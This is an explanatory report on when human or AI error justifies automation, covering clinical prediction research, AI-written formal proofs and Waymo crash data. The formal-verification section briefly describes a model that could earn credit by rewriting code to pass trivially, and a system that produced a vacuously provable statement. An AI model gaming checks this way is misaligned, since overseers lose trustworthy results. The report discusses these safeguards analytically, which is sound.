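# Human error and AI error: when mistakes are a reason to automate and when they are a reason to keep people

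## Two arguments from error

Human error is one of the oldest reasons to automate a job, and machine error is one of the most common reasons not to. Both reasons now come up in the same discussions because artificial intelligence (AI) can attempt work, such as answering customers or diagnosing patients, in which both people and machines make mistakes. Neither reason is enough on its own, because an employer who knows that one party makes mistakes still needs to know whether the other makes fewer and how serious the mistakes of each would be.

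An online retailer that receives refund requests every day can have staff look up each order and decide, or it can give the work to an AI tool. Staff will sometimes refuse refunds that the company owes or pay refunds that it does not owe. The tool will make the same mistakes, and it may also make things up. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist.

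Such a tool usually runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of text. A simple chatbot only answers, while an AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. A refund agent, for example, could find the order, check it against the returns policy and send the payment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts software as an agent only if the language model directs the workflow. When a chatbot makes a false statement, someone still has to act on it before any money is paid, but an agent can send a mistaken payment itself.

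Four more terms recur. The error rate is the share of cases, or of units of exposure such as miles, in which the work comes out wrong. Severity is how much harm an error does once it has happened. The catch rate is the share of errors that a check finds before they do harm. The human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same work, and it gives the AI system something to beat. The first three combine roughly like this:

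harm per case = error rate × (1 − catch rate) × severity

Suppose staff get four refunds in a hundred wrong and a supervisor catches three of the four, while a tool gets two in a hundred wrong and nobody catches either. One staff error reaches a customer, compared with two from the tool. If the errors are equally severe, the tool does twice the harm despite having half the error rate. This calculation is crude, because it gives caught errors no weight and ignores whether errors arrive all at once, but it shows why error rates alone are not enough to choose between staff and the tool.

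### The case for automating

In premise form, the first argument runs:

1. People make mistakes at this task.
2. The machine makes fewer mistakes at the same task.
3. The machine's mistakes cost no more than people's mistakes.
4. So the machine should do the task.

People who make this argument tend to dwell on premise 1, although it adds the least to the argument, since it follows from premise 2 and hardly anyone disputes it. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, the economist David Autor and Google's James Manyika (2025) give two examples of uneven human performance. Patients who have surgery on a Friday fare worse than patients treated on other days, and people sitting a standardised test are more likely to fail an equally easy question if it comes later in the paper. These are good reasons to look for something better, but they aren't evidence that a given machine is better.

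The argument depends on premise 2, the premise that advocates most often assert without figures. Fin's *Why do we expect our AI products to be flawless?*, from a company that sells a customer-service AI, is typical. It complains that buyers reject the product after seeing one wrong answer, yet their human team "makes way more mistakes all the time". That may be true of many support teams, but the company gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the claim.

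Even with figures, how people and AI compare depends heavily on which people supply the baseline. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, looks at a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT 3.5 with physicians who had answered 195 questions on a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. Collins finds the weakness of the human answers more striking than the strength of the chatbot's. Doctors replying to strangers online are a fair baseline for a forum but a poor one for a clinic, where the doctor knows the patient and is responsible for the result.

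Premise 3 is easy to overlook, but it matters because automation can change the kind of mistakes made, and how much harm each one does, as well as their number. *ACME*, a USENIX conference slide on computer operations, calls it an irony that automation does not cure human error but shifts some errors from operators to designers, whose errors are harder to detect and fix. A clerk who misreads the returns policy gets only that clerk's cases wrong, while a designer who writes the policy wrongly into the tool's instructions gets everybody's cases wrong and may not find out until customers complain.

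### The case for keeping people

The second argument has a fork in the middle:

1. AI makes mistakes at this task.
2. People make fewer mistakes at it, or they notice and repair their mistakes and learn from them.
3. So people should keep the task.

The first branch of premise 2 reverses the other side's claim, and for some work it is plausible. A forum post, *Humans are very reliable agents*, collects cases in which people almost never fail fatally. In one, a military setting, there are about ten accidental deaths a year and roughly a billion rounds fired, or one death per hundred million rounds. That rate is impressive, but it leaves out careless shots that hit no one. It also reflects drill, supervision and safety catches as well as individual care. It is therefore weak evidence about the human error rate but rather better evidence about what people achieve inside a well-designed system,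 which leads to the second branch.

In this argument, a defender of human work can admit that people err more often at the start, because what matters is what happens after the error. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that societies have had a very long time to build safeguards against common human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because a dealer who does one job for too long starts making mistakes. Hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments after it. Double-entry bookkeeping helps catch errors in accounts, and appeal courts can correct wrong verdicts.

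However, most of these safeguards belong to the organisation, which can put checks around a machine too. So the second branch needs more than the observation that people's errors get repaired. Either checks designed for human mistakes must work less well on AI mistakes, or an AI system must keep making mistakes that a person would stop making once corrected. Schneier and Sanders hold that AI's mistakes are strange enough to require new safeguards. One of the main points in dispute is whether that difference will last or can be removed with engineering effort.

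### Why the comparison decides

Without their comparative premises, both arguments have the form "X makes mistakes, so use Y". Staff and the tool both make mistakes, so the form supports replacing staff with the tool and also replacing the tool with staff. Anyone who followed it consistently would keep switching the refund desk between the two. The form is therefore invalid, because a valid form cannot lead from true premises to incompatible conclusions.

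The company needs to know how the tool compares with the people it could actually put on the job. *The Best Available Human Standard*, an essay in business professor Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, proposes a rule for judging whether to use AI, based on whether the best AI available at a particular time and place would do better than the best human actually able to help there. For a retailer with a trained refunds team, that human is a member of the team. For a one-person shop at midnight, it may be a tired owner, or nobody. The same tool can therefore pass in one firm and fail in another. Mollick wrote when GPT-4 was the leading model, and thought the AI of that time was not yet good or safe enough for education, health care or mental health, but the rule does not depend on the model.

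Once the comparisons are made, both arguments can be sound, provided they are about different tasks. When a customer returns an unopened item within thirty days, the order record and the policy are enough to decide the case, and a machine that reads both correctly will probably do better than a clerk at the end of a shift. When another customer says that the parcel came too late for a funeral, that an employee promised an exception by phone, and that the record is wrong, a person who can ask, listen and reconsider may do better. Both cases count as "refunds", and much of the disagreement about automating a job comes from people having different parts of it in mind.

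OpenAI divides refund work in a similar way, even though it sells the models. Its guide lists refund approval among the decisions that require judgment and therefore suit an agent, and suggests that ordinary rule-based software may be enough for workflows that don't require it. The guide also says that large refunds need human oversight until confidence in the agent's reliability grows.

People also care about things other than error. David Heinemeier Hansson (2025), in *Human service is luxury*, writes that customers "need more than correct answers" and that good service offers understanding as well. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of 2,357 American adults. Each rated a sample from 940 occupations twice, first with AI as it stood and then with an imagined AI that outperformed people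 at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% to 58% of occupations, but the imagined improvement made no difference for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. So a large part of the resistance is about performance, and a better machine would answer it, but comparing error rates will not settle the smaller part that has nothing to do with error.

### Two intuitions

When deciding whether to trust a machine, most people rely on rough ideas rather than working through premises. Two of these ideas underlie the two arguments.

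One argument is that automation is acceptable where the task is well understood and the execution is reliable. Here, a task is well understood when someone can state the procedure or check the result, and knows the range of cases that will come up. Autor and Manyika give the automatic transmission, the lift and the electronic tollbooth as examples. Nobody wants to help a lift find its floor, or would tolerate one that regularly stuck between floors. They conclude that an automation tool must be nearly flawless almost all of the time.

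That is a much higher bar than premise 2 of the case for automating, which requires only that the machine do better than people. Part of the difference makes sense because, in their account, an automation tool works without oversight, so the catch rate drops towards zero and the error rate has to fall to compensate. But they also mention self-checkout lines and computerised airline phone agents as automation that does not perform better than people, and businesses use both. Near-perfection therefore seems necessary more for people to be content with automation than for businesses to adopt it.

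Workers' preferences fit this first intuition fairly well. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks they do on computers. For 46.1% of the tasks, the people who do them leaned towards letting an AI agent take over, often citing repetitiveness. The AI experts who rated the same tasks saw less need for human involvement in occupations with more routine work and easily checked results. But 28% of the workers voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI in their daily work, and 45% of that group, or about one worker in eight overall, distrusted its accuracy, capability or reliability. Fear of losing their job came second, at 23% of the group. The answers date from the first five months of 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. The survey is better evidence of what makes people willing to hand over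 work than of how well a machine would do it.

The other intuition is that people deserve trust where the work depends on feedback and correction. Nobody can write down the right answer beforehand in such work, so the worker makes an attempt, sees how the customer or patient responds, and adjusts. Autor and Manyika place expert judgment "precisely where the rules are not enough", and give caring for a cancer patient and planning a lesson as examples. They add that even the best experts are fallible and inconsistent, so the intuition is only that people are better placed to recover from bad work.

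Both ideas are older than the technology. In *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, Turing (1947) said that the builders of the first computers meant to give them "only jobs which have been thought out in detail", so that the user always understood what was going on. He asked whether this had to continue. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," he said, and he proposed that such a machine should have contact with human beings so that it could adapt to their standards. Turing saw the lack of learning as a limitation of the machines of the day that later ones might not have.

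The two intuitions can conflict over the same work. Payroll, for example, has written rules and a checkable result, but employers still count on someone to complain when a payslip is wrong. Only measurement can show which intuition to follow in such cases.

### "Computer good"

Many people think that even a favourable measurement would not be enough. Heinemeier Hansson, of the software company 37signals, argues that a robot that is only as good as a human will not be acceptable, and that it has to be "computer good", meaning virtually perfect.

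His main example is driving. Road accidents killed 42,795 people in the United States in 2022. If one company's cars did half the country's driving and were twice as safe as human drivers, they would prevent more than 10,000 deaths a year, but more than 10,000 people would still die in cars for which that company was responsible. If the cars were ten times safer still, the company would answer for about 1,000 deaths a year. He thinks medicine is even harder. He expects AI to diagnose most diseases better than the average primary-care doctor, but asks how many misdiagnoses a healthcare AI company could make before malpractice suits put it out of business. For customer service, he guesses that a robot might need an error rate of 0.01% to be preferred to a person who is wrong 1% of the time, though he says he does not know the real figure.

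This double standard does not challenge the premises of the case for automating. Heinemeier Hansson grants that the machine may err less but denies that people will therefore accept it. He treats two separate causes as one. The first is psychological, in that people may forgive a person for a mistake that they would not forgive in a machine. The second is legal, since a single company would answer for harms that millions of drivers now answer for separately, and that would remain a problem even if nobody felt any special anger at robots. Turing complained about the psychological cause in 1947. He said that when a mathematician blunders while trying out a new method, we overlook it and allow another attempt, but the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". He asked for "fair play" for the machine, arguing that a machine that must be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

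To test these premises, the report first covers what makes a task well understood, because both arguments are about "this task" and someone has to say where it begins and ends. It then covers measured error rates, which bear on premise 2 of each argument, and differences in reliability, which bear on whether comparing error rates is enough. The discussion of premise 3 of the case for automating, about cost, returns to the refund desk. Separate sections cover learning from mistakes and catching them, which make up the second branch of the case for keeping people. The report then discusses the double standard together with forgiveness, blame and liability, and the experience of employers who replaced staff, which is a practical test of the first argument's conclusion.

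## What makes a task well enough understood to automate

Whether a task suits a machine depends partly on how well people understand it. A task is well understood if people know the range of cases it involves and can either state a procedure for doing it or check the result.

Stating a procedure means writing down steps that a stranger could follow to reach the same answer, such as "refund the full price if the item is unopened and comes back within thirty days" rather than "refund where it seems fair." Checking a result means telling whether it is right without trusting whoever did the work, preferably with less effort than redoing it. For example, trying a proposed combination on a lock takes seconds, even if finding the combination takes hours. The range of cases is the easiest of the three to misjudge, because the cases that would break a procedure may not have arrived yet. A returns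 policy that a shop wrote before it sold gift cards may work for years, then give a senseless result when a return involves one.

Whether a task is well understood doesn't depend on whether it is routine, easy or low-stakes, although people often use those words to mean well understood. A receptionist who puts distressed callers through first does so every day, but probably can't say what distress sounds like. Converting a company's accounts when its country adopts a new currency happens only once, yet the rules cover all of it. Recognising a friend in a crowd is easy, but nobody can write instructions for it, while multiplying two forty-digit numbers is hard for a person even though the method is taught in school. A bad choice of film wastes only an evening, yet no one can state how to choose well. Working out a drug dose from body weight is simple arithmetic, but a mistake can kill the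 patient. High stakes are a reason to want better evidence that a task passes the tests, but they don't determine whether it passes.

### From lists of abilities to Polanyi's paradox

An older way to divide work between people and machines was to ask what each does better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which contains what engineers now call Fitts's list. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and reasoning deductively, and doing many things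 at once.

The list compared people with the machines of 1951, and long-term storage is only the most obvious entry that has since reversed. Later lists have gone out of date faster. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings*, written around 2022 from 30 case studies, includes the clothing retailer Stitch Fix. Its human stylists read customers' notes, which might mention, for example, that a husband was coming home from a posting overseas, because the recommendation system could not use them. The article acknowledged that readers in 2032 might find it quaint, but the Stitch Fix example is already out of date because language models now routinely read notes of this kind.

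A list of abilities shows what was hard for machines in a particular year, but not why. David Autor offered an explanation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). The paradox is named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. Programmers had to write down every step of a task, so they struggled to automate tasks whose steps people could not state, even those people did effortlessly. Autor's examples include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph. This is why computers took over bookkeeping, which requires training, long before they could do much of a kitchen porter's work.

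Autor described two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the machine meets only cases it can handle, as they do in warehouses where robots carry shelves across a floor closed to people. Or they can use machine learning, in which the machine infers a rule from examples. Simplifying the surroundings is harder than it sounds. Autor and Manyika recall the "factory of the future" that General Motors opened in Saginaw, Michigan, in 1984, where robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another. Fitting a bumper is a very well-specified task, but only for a worker who can tell which car has arrived. The company closed the factory in 1992.

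### Formulas against experts

Even when experts can't state the procedure they follow, a stated rule can do as well as they do or better. *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, reviewed about twenty studies that compared the judgment of clinicians and other professionals with a statistical rule, on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a patient would respond to treatment. In every study the rule did as well as the professionals or better, although many of the rules were not the best that the data allowed.

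*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove, David Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined 136 studies that compared people's judgment with fixed rules in predicting health outcomes and human behaviour. On average the rules were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and people in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly tied. The rules' advantage held across kinds of judge and levels of experience, and people did worse relative to the rules when they had interviewed the person concerned. In a 1996 preface to his 1954 book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of studies that favoured the clinician at "not more than 5 percent".

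The ties in the meta-analysis make the rules' average advantage over the experts modest. But a rule that only equals a clinician is still much cheaper, so a tie is usually enough to justify automating.

Rules win largely because they are consistent. Give a formula the same file twice and it produces the same answer, while a clinician may weigh the file differently after a bad night or a memorable patient. Psychologists describe the effect with what they call the lens model, which in simplified form is:

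accuracy = predictability of the outcome × soundness of the expert's weighting × consistency of the expert

Each term is a correlation, normally between 0 and 1. Suppose the known facts predict the outcome at 0.6, the expert weights them almost correctly at 0.9, and the expert applies those weights with a consistency of 0.7. Accuracy is then about 0.38. A formula that applies the expert's own weights the same way every time has a consistency of 1, which raises accuracy to 0.54 without adding any knowledge. Lewis Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists who had judged whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic from the patients' personality tests. For most of the psychologists, a simple formula fitted to their own judgments was more accurate than they were.

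The simplified equation leaves out what the expert notices but the formula cannot use. Meehl recognized that this matters and gave the standard example. Suppose a formula predicts, with high probability, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a cast that won't fit in a cinema seat. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the observer should overrule it. In terms of the three tests, this case lies outside the range the formula's designers had in mind.

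Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl answered the broken-leg objection in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). When clinicians are allowed to override a formula, they see too many exceptions, so their mistaken corrections outnumber their good ones. A broken leg is unmistakable and almost certain to keep someone from going to the cinema, but most hunches about a patient are neither that clear nor that predictive. Their argument supports allowing overrides only for facts as clear and predictive as a broken leg, and recording how those overrides turn out.

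Some exceptions are also common enough to build into the rule. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a life-insurance risk system that could not tell why an applicant had taken a certain anti-nausea drug, which doctors give to both chemotherapy patients and pregnant women. An underwriter would see the difference at once and would be right to overrule the system, but the lasting fix is to give the system the diagnosis as well as the prescription.

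The psychologist Gordon Allport raised a more basic objection. He denied that the rate for a group gives the chance for one member of it. If 80% of delinquents with a certain background reoffend, any particular delinquent will still either reoffend or not. That is true, but it applies equally to a clinician's prediction, which is also uncertain and also has to be made before the outcome is known. Over many cases, the method that is right more often is the better one to use, unless its errors do more harm.

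That exception is one reason the studies do not settle the matter for every kind of judgment. Overall accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as one error each, and the studies rarely report enough to weigh them by severity. Researchers could also make the comparison only where someone had recorded the outcomes, so the evidence comes from work whose results can be checked, at least in bulk and after the fact. And people often supplied the information that the formula combined. In one early comparison, with psychiatric patients, the inputs were rather vague impressions of the sort the raters formed in their daily work. So this research is very good evidence for using a rule to weigh information, but it provides little evidence about whether people or machines should gather it.

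### Doing the task without the procedure

With a formula or an ordinary program, understanding the procedure and executing it reliably go together, because the machine follows steps that someone has written down. Apart from bugs, a person who reads the code can tell what it will do in the next case. Language models can perform a task without anyone understanding the procedure. They can write a persuasive paragraph, one of the tasks on Autor's list, although no one, including their developers, can state how to write one. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output fits its examples, and no one can read those numbers as a procedure.

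The separation also affects tasks whose procedure is clear. A retailer can put its returns policy into a model's instructions, and everyone involved may understand that policy. The model still produces a likely response to the policy and the customer's message, rather than executing the policy as a program would. The response will usually be right, but a manager can't tell from reading the policy what the system will do with an oddly worded request, the way they could from reading a program.

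For the same reason, Meehl's result does not carry over to language models. The formulas did better than clinicians largely because they gave the same answer to the same file, and a language model can answer differently when someone repeats or rephrases a question. It may have other advantages over a clinician, such as breadth of knowledge, but each needs its own evidence. Understanding a task is therefore a good argument for automating it with ordinary software, but to justify using a language model, an employer also has to measure how well the model does the task or find a way to check each result.

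### Checking in place of understanding

When work can be checked well enough, it hardly matters how unreliable the worker is. The clearest example in computer programming is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. A separate program, the proof checker, goes through the proof step by step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense when it writes such a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

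Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project of this kind with a company called Theorem. The language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The method starts from a fuzz harness, a small test program that many libraries already have, which feeds the library random data to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pre-QED* that software turns each harness into a theorem that the program will end normally, without a memory error, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude writes a proof, and the checker accepts or rejects it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version.

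The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to try. A typical proof runs to some 600,000 lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines. No team of people could review that much, but they don't have to, because the checker does. For comparison, human experts needed about twenty person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system, which had taken two person-years to build.

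The checker catches almost every invalid proof, so the catch rate in the formula for harm per case is very close to 1, and the error rate affects only how many attempts are needed. If one attempt in ten succeeds, and attempts are independent, a proof takes ten attempts on average. A very unreliable worker is acceptable only when the check is nearly perfect. Most checks are weaker than this, which makes it risky to keep trying until something passes. Suppose a check passes all correct work and catches 99% of errors. About 0.1% of the accepted work is wrong if the worker is wrong one time in ten, but this rises to about 8% if the worker is wrong nine times in ten, because far more bad work reaches the check for every good piece.

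Even a perfect proof checker checks only the theorem it is given. Lim and colleagues give the example of a small library that lets a program open a file, read from it in pieces and close it. The theorem covers a harness that opens the file, reads once and closes it, and the proof that this never crashes is valid. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file will run 16 bytes past the end. Reading in pieces is normal use, so the library has a real bug that the theorem doesn't cover. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that allow every legal order of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries, though they expect the theorems to be harder to prove. In terms of the three tests, the proof checks the result, but only for the range of cases set by whoever chose the harness.

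The theorem also has to match what people want. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an AI system that had to translate a false claim into a formal statement. The claim was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. They also cite an AI agent whose formal statements passed the computer's check 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which has an interest in the view that specifications need experts, but the algebra is easy to confirm.

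The project with Theorem avoided this failure because software generated the theorems mechanically from tests that developers had written. It still had to guard against a related failure, in which a model could earn credit for proofs by rewriting a library so that it trivially never crashes. It therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited the logs.

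Some software can't be proved correct because there is no exact definition of what it should do. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026), who is optimistic about the method in general, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what an engine should do, but for a seat they have only guidelines, users' demands and taste. The same is true outside software. A bookkeeper can check an account against the bank statement, but an apology to a customer has no comparable record to check it against. Where no automatic check exists, a person has to judge the output, which people may or may not do well.

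### Automation tools and collaboration tools

Autor and Manyika base their advice on a distinction between two kinds of tool. An automation tool, such as a dishwasher, replaces the user's expertise. A collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope or a chain saw, requires that expertise and extends it. A doctor understands a patient better with a stethoscope than without one, even if the stethoscope is far from infallible, because the doctor supplies the judgment.

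Autor and Manyika also argue, more controversially, that a machine designed to automate a task makes a bad collaborator if it falls short. They point to Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off as designed, and a startled crew with little recent practice in flying by hand had to take control amid a flood of warnings. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. If the display fails, the pilot is already flying. They therefore don't see partial automation as a step towards full automation. Where a human expert must be ready to take over, they would prefer a tool designed for collaboration from the start.

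The argument is persuasive for cockpits, where a failure leaves seconds to respond, but weaker where a failed attempt can simply be repeated. The system automated the proving even though Claude was not a nearly flawless prover and no expert corrected its proofs line by line. Autor and Manyika wrote in August 2025 that AI probably would not be ready for full automation for most of the next decade. For proofs of this kind, it was ready in fourteen months, with a checker to catch failed attempts.

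Their advice is sounder for what they call expert decisions, which are high-stakes, one-off choices whose right answer is unclear and often unknowable. A cancer patient's treatment plan, for example, can't be checked the way a proof can. But Meehl's evidence narrows the claim even here. Nobody can check in advance whether a particular patient will relapse, but a hospital can score a thousand such predictions a few years later, and a rule may score better than the staff. The treatment decision also depends on what the patient wants, and no later score will show whether the doctor understood that correctly.

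The distinction also applies within a single job. At a refund desk, ordinary software can handle a refund for an unopened item. When a parcel arrived too late for a funeral, AI is better used to find the delivery record and any earlier exceptions and give them to an employee, who calls the customer and decides.

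## Comparing error rates on the same work

An employer who has chosen a task, such as refunds for unopened items, still has to find out whether people or the machine make fewer errors. For a fair comparison, both need the same cases, since the side with easier cases will look better, and the same definition of error. Their errors also have to be reported equally completely, because a side that reports every minor error will look worse than one that leaves out serious ones. The comparison also needs a human baseline, which could be the average person doing the work, the best one, or the one the employer would actually hire.

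Few comparisons meet all these conditions. Driving comes closest, because police forces have recorded crashes for decades, governments estimate how far people drive, and American regulators require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Its safety page reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates are 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that works out to about 3 serious crashes for Waymo, compared with about 58 for human drivers, and about 180 injury crashes, compared with more than 1,000. The counts include crashes that were someone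 else's fault.

The human crash rate depends heavily on location. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The resulting human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The injury crash rate of Waymo's San Francisco cars was 90% below the San Francisco benchmark, but would be only 66% below the Phoenix one.

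Waymo also raises the human injury rate to include unreported crashes, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower, rather than 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, where its rate is 95% lower.

The advantage varies with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car ahead but can do much less about the car behind, and in most of the remaining collisions the Waymo car was hit from behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined driverless crashes from every company that reports them. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit another vehicle about 12 times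 for every 100 times another vehicle hit it. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking by the driverless cars could produce the same pattern, although Jang found no sign of this in the data.

One objection is that Waymo does this analysis itself, using its own mileage counts and crash reports. Zipper (2026) interviewed independent researchers in January 2026 for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* and found them unconvinced. One of them, Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, said he had not yet seen an unbiased and transparent analysis.

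Six months later the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, published one. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' reports of driverless-car crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They then compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes, and 81% fewer that injured anyone.

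| Injury crashes | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Waymo's cars, per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The two analyses found nearly the same reduction but used different underlying rates. Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for crashes that people fail to report, and instead left out many of Waymo's minor ones. They also took their human baseline from whole urban areas, without weighting it towards the streets that Waymo uses. For San Francisco they put the human injury rate at 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's figure for human drivers. If Waymo's cars mostly drive in the dense and dangerous middle of the city, the smaller advantage that Teoh and colleagues found there (35% fewer crashes of all severities) is probably an underestimate.

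Their data also show that the result depends on whether crashes are defined the same way for people and driverless cars. Companies had to report almost any contact, and Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of the reports that the researchers kept. Over 50 million miles, that is 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 4.06. But the researchers judged 308 of the 372 too minor for an ordinary driver to report, and excluding them lowers Waymo's rate to 1.28, well below the human rate.

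The IIHS check used independent methods, but it relied on mileage supplied by Waymo and on Waymo's descriptions of its own crashes. Jang's results suggest that the wording of such descriptions matters. He had a language model read them and identify which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the record of where the vehicles made contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7. Outsiders can't repeat the IIHS check for other firms' crash rates. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage.

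Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Across all operators, Jang found injuries in 28% of the driverless crashes he compared and 66% of the human ones, and empty cars explained about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82% less common. This is good evidence that violent crashes are less frequent, but empty cars still account for part of the reduction in injuries.

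All these figures compare Waymo with human drivers on average, including those who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues defend this baseline because it measures how people actually drive, but they distinguish that from how well a person could drive. The average is the right baseline for a city that wants fewer injuries, because robotaxis share the road with these drivers and partly replace them. A taxi firm deciding whether to keep its drivers would want to compare the cars with sober professionals, but Waymo says no public data allow this across a wide range of crashes. The closest substitute is a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the whole driving population and 90% fewer than people in recent cars, so newer cars explain little of the gap. The study does not show how much the gap would shrink if the human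 drivers were better.

Waymo also leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, although *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides the human benchmarks. In November 2026, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports. Waymo could still have an excellent record on city streets, because freeway construction zones present different situations. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that hits nobody, such as Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses.

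### The 94% figure

Long before anyone had such data, advocates of driverless cars relied on a much simpler number. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) attributed 94% of crashes to drivers. People took this to mean that human error causes 94% of serious accidents, and many suggested that automation could prevent them.

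In an NHTSA survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007, investigators gave each crash one "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events that led to it, and assigned it to the driver in 94% of cases. NHTSA warned against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash. If a driver takes an unlit bend too fast because the warning sign has fallen down, the critical reason is the driver's speed, but replacing the sign might also have prevented the crash.

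Even if drivers had caused every one of those crashes, replacing them would not remove 94%. The number of crashes after automation is:

crashes before − crashes the machine avoids + crashes the machine adds

Suppose that human error causes 94 of every 100 crashes. If a machine avoids two-thirds of those but causes 10 new ones, about 47 crashes remain, so automation has reduced crashes by 53% rather than 94%. The 94% figure is the most that automation could prevent by eliminating human error. It doesn't show how many of those crashes a machine would avoid or how many new ones it would cause.

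In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020), Alexandra Mueller, Jessica Cicchino and David Zuby of IIHS used crashes from the same federal survey to estimate how many a machine would avoid. They found that only about a third resulted purely from the driver failing to perceive a hazard or being incapacitated, for example by drink or sleep. A car with good sensors would avoid those almost automatically. Most of the rest involved choices such as speeding, which a driverless car avoids only if its designers put safety ahead of the passenger's wish to arrive quickly. Waymo has since reduced crashes by much more than a third on city streets, so its cars presumably also make more cautious choices.

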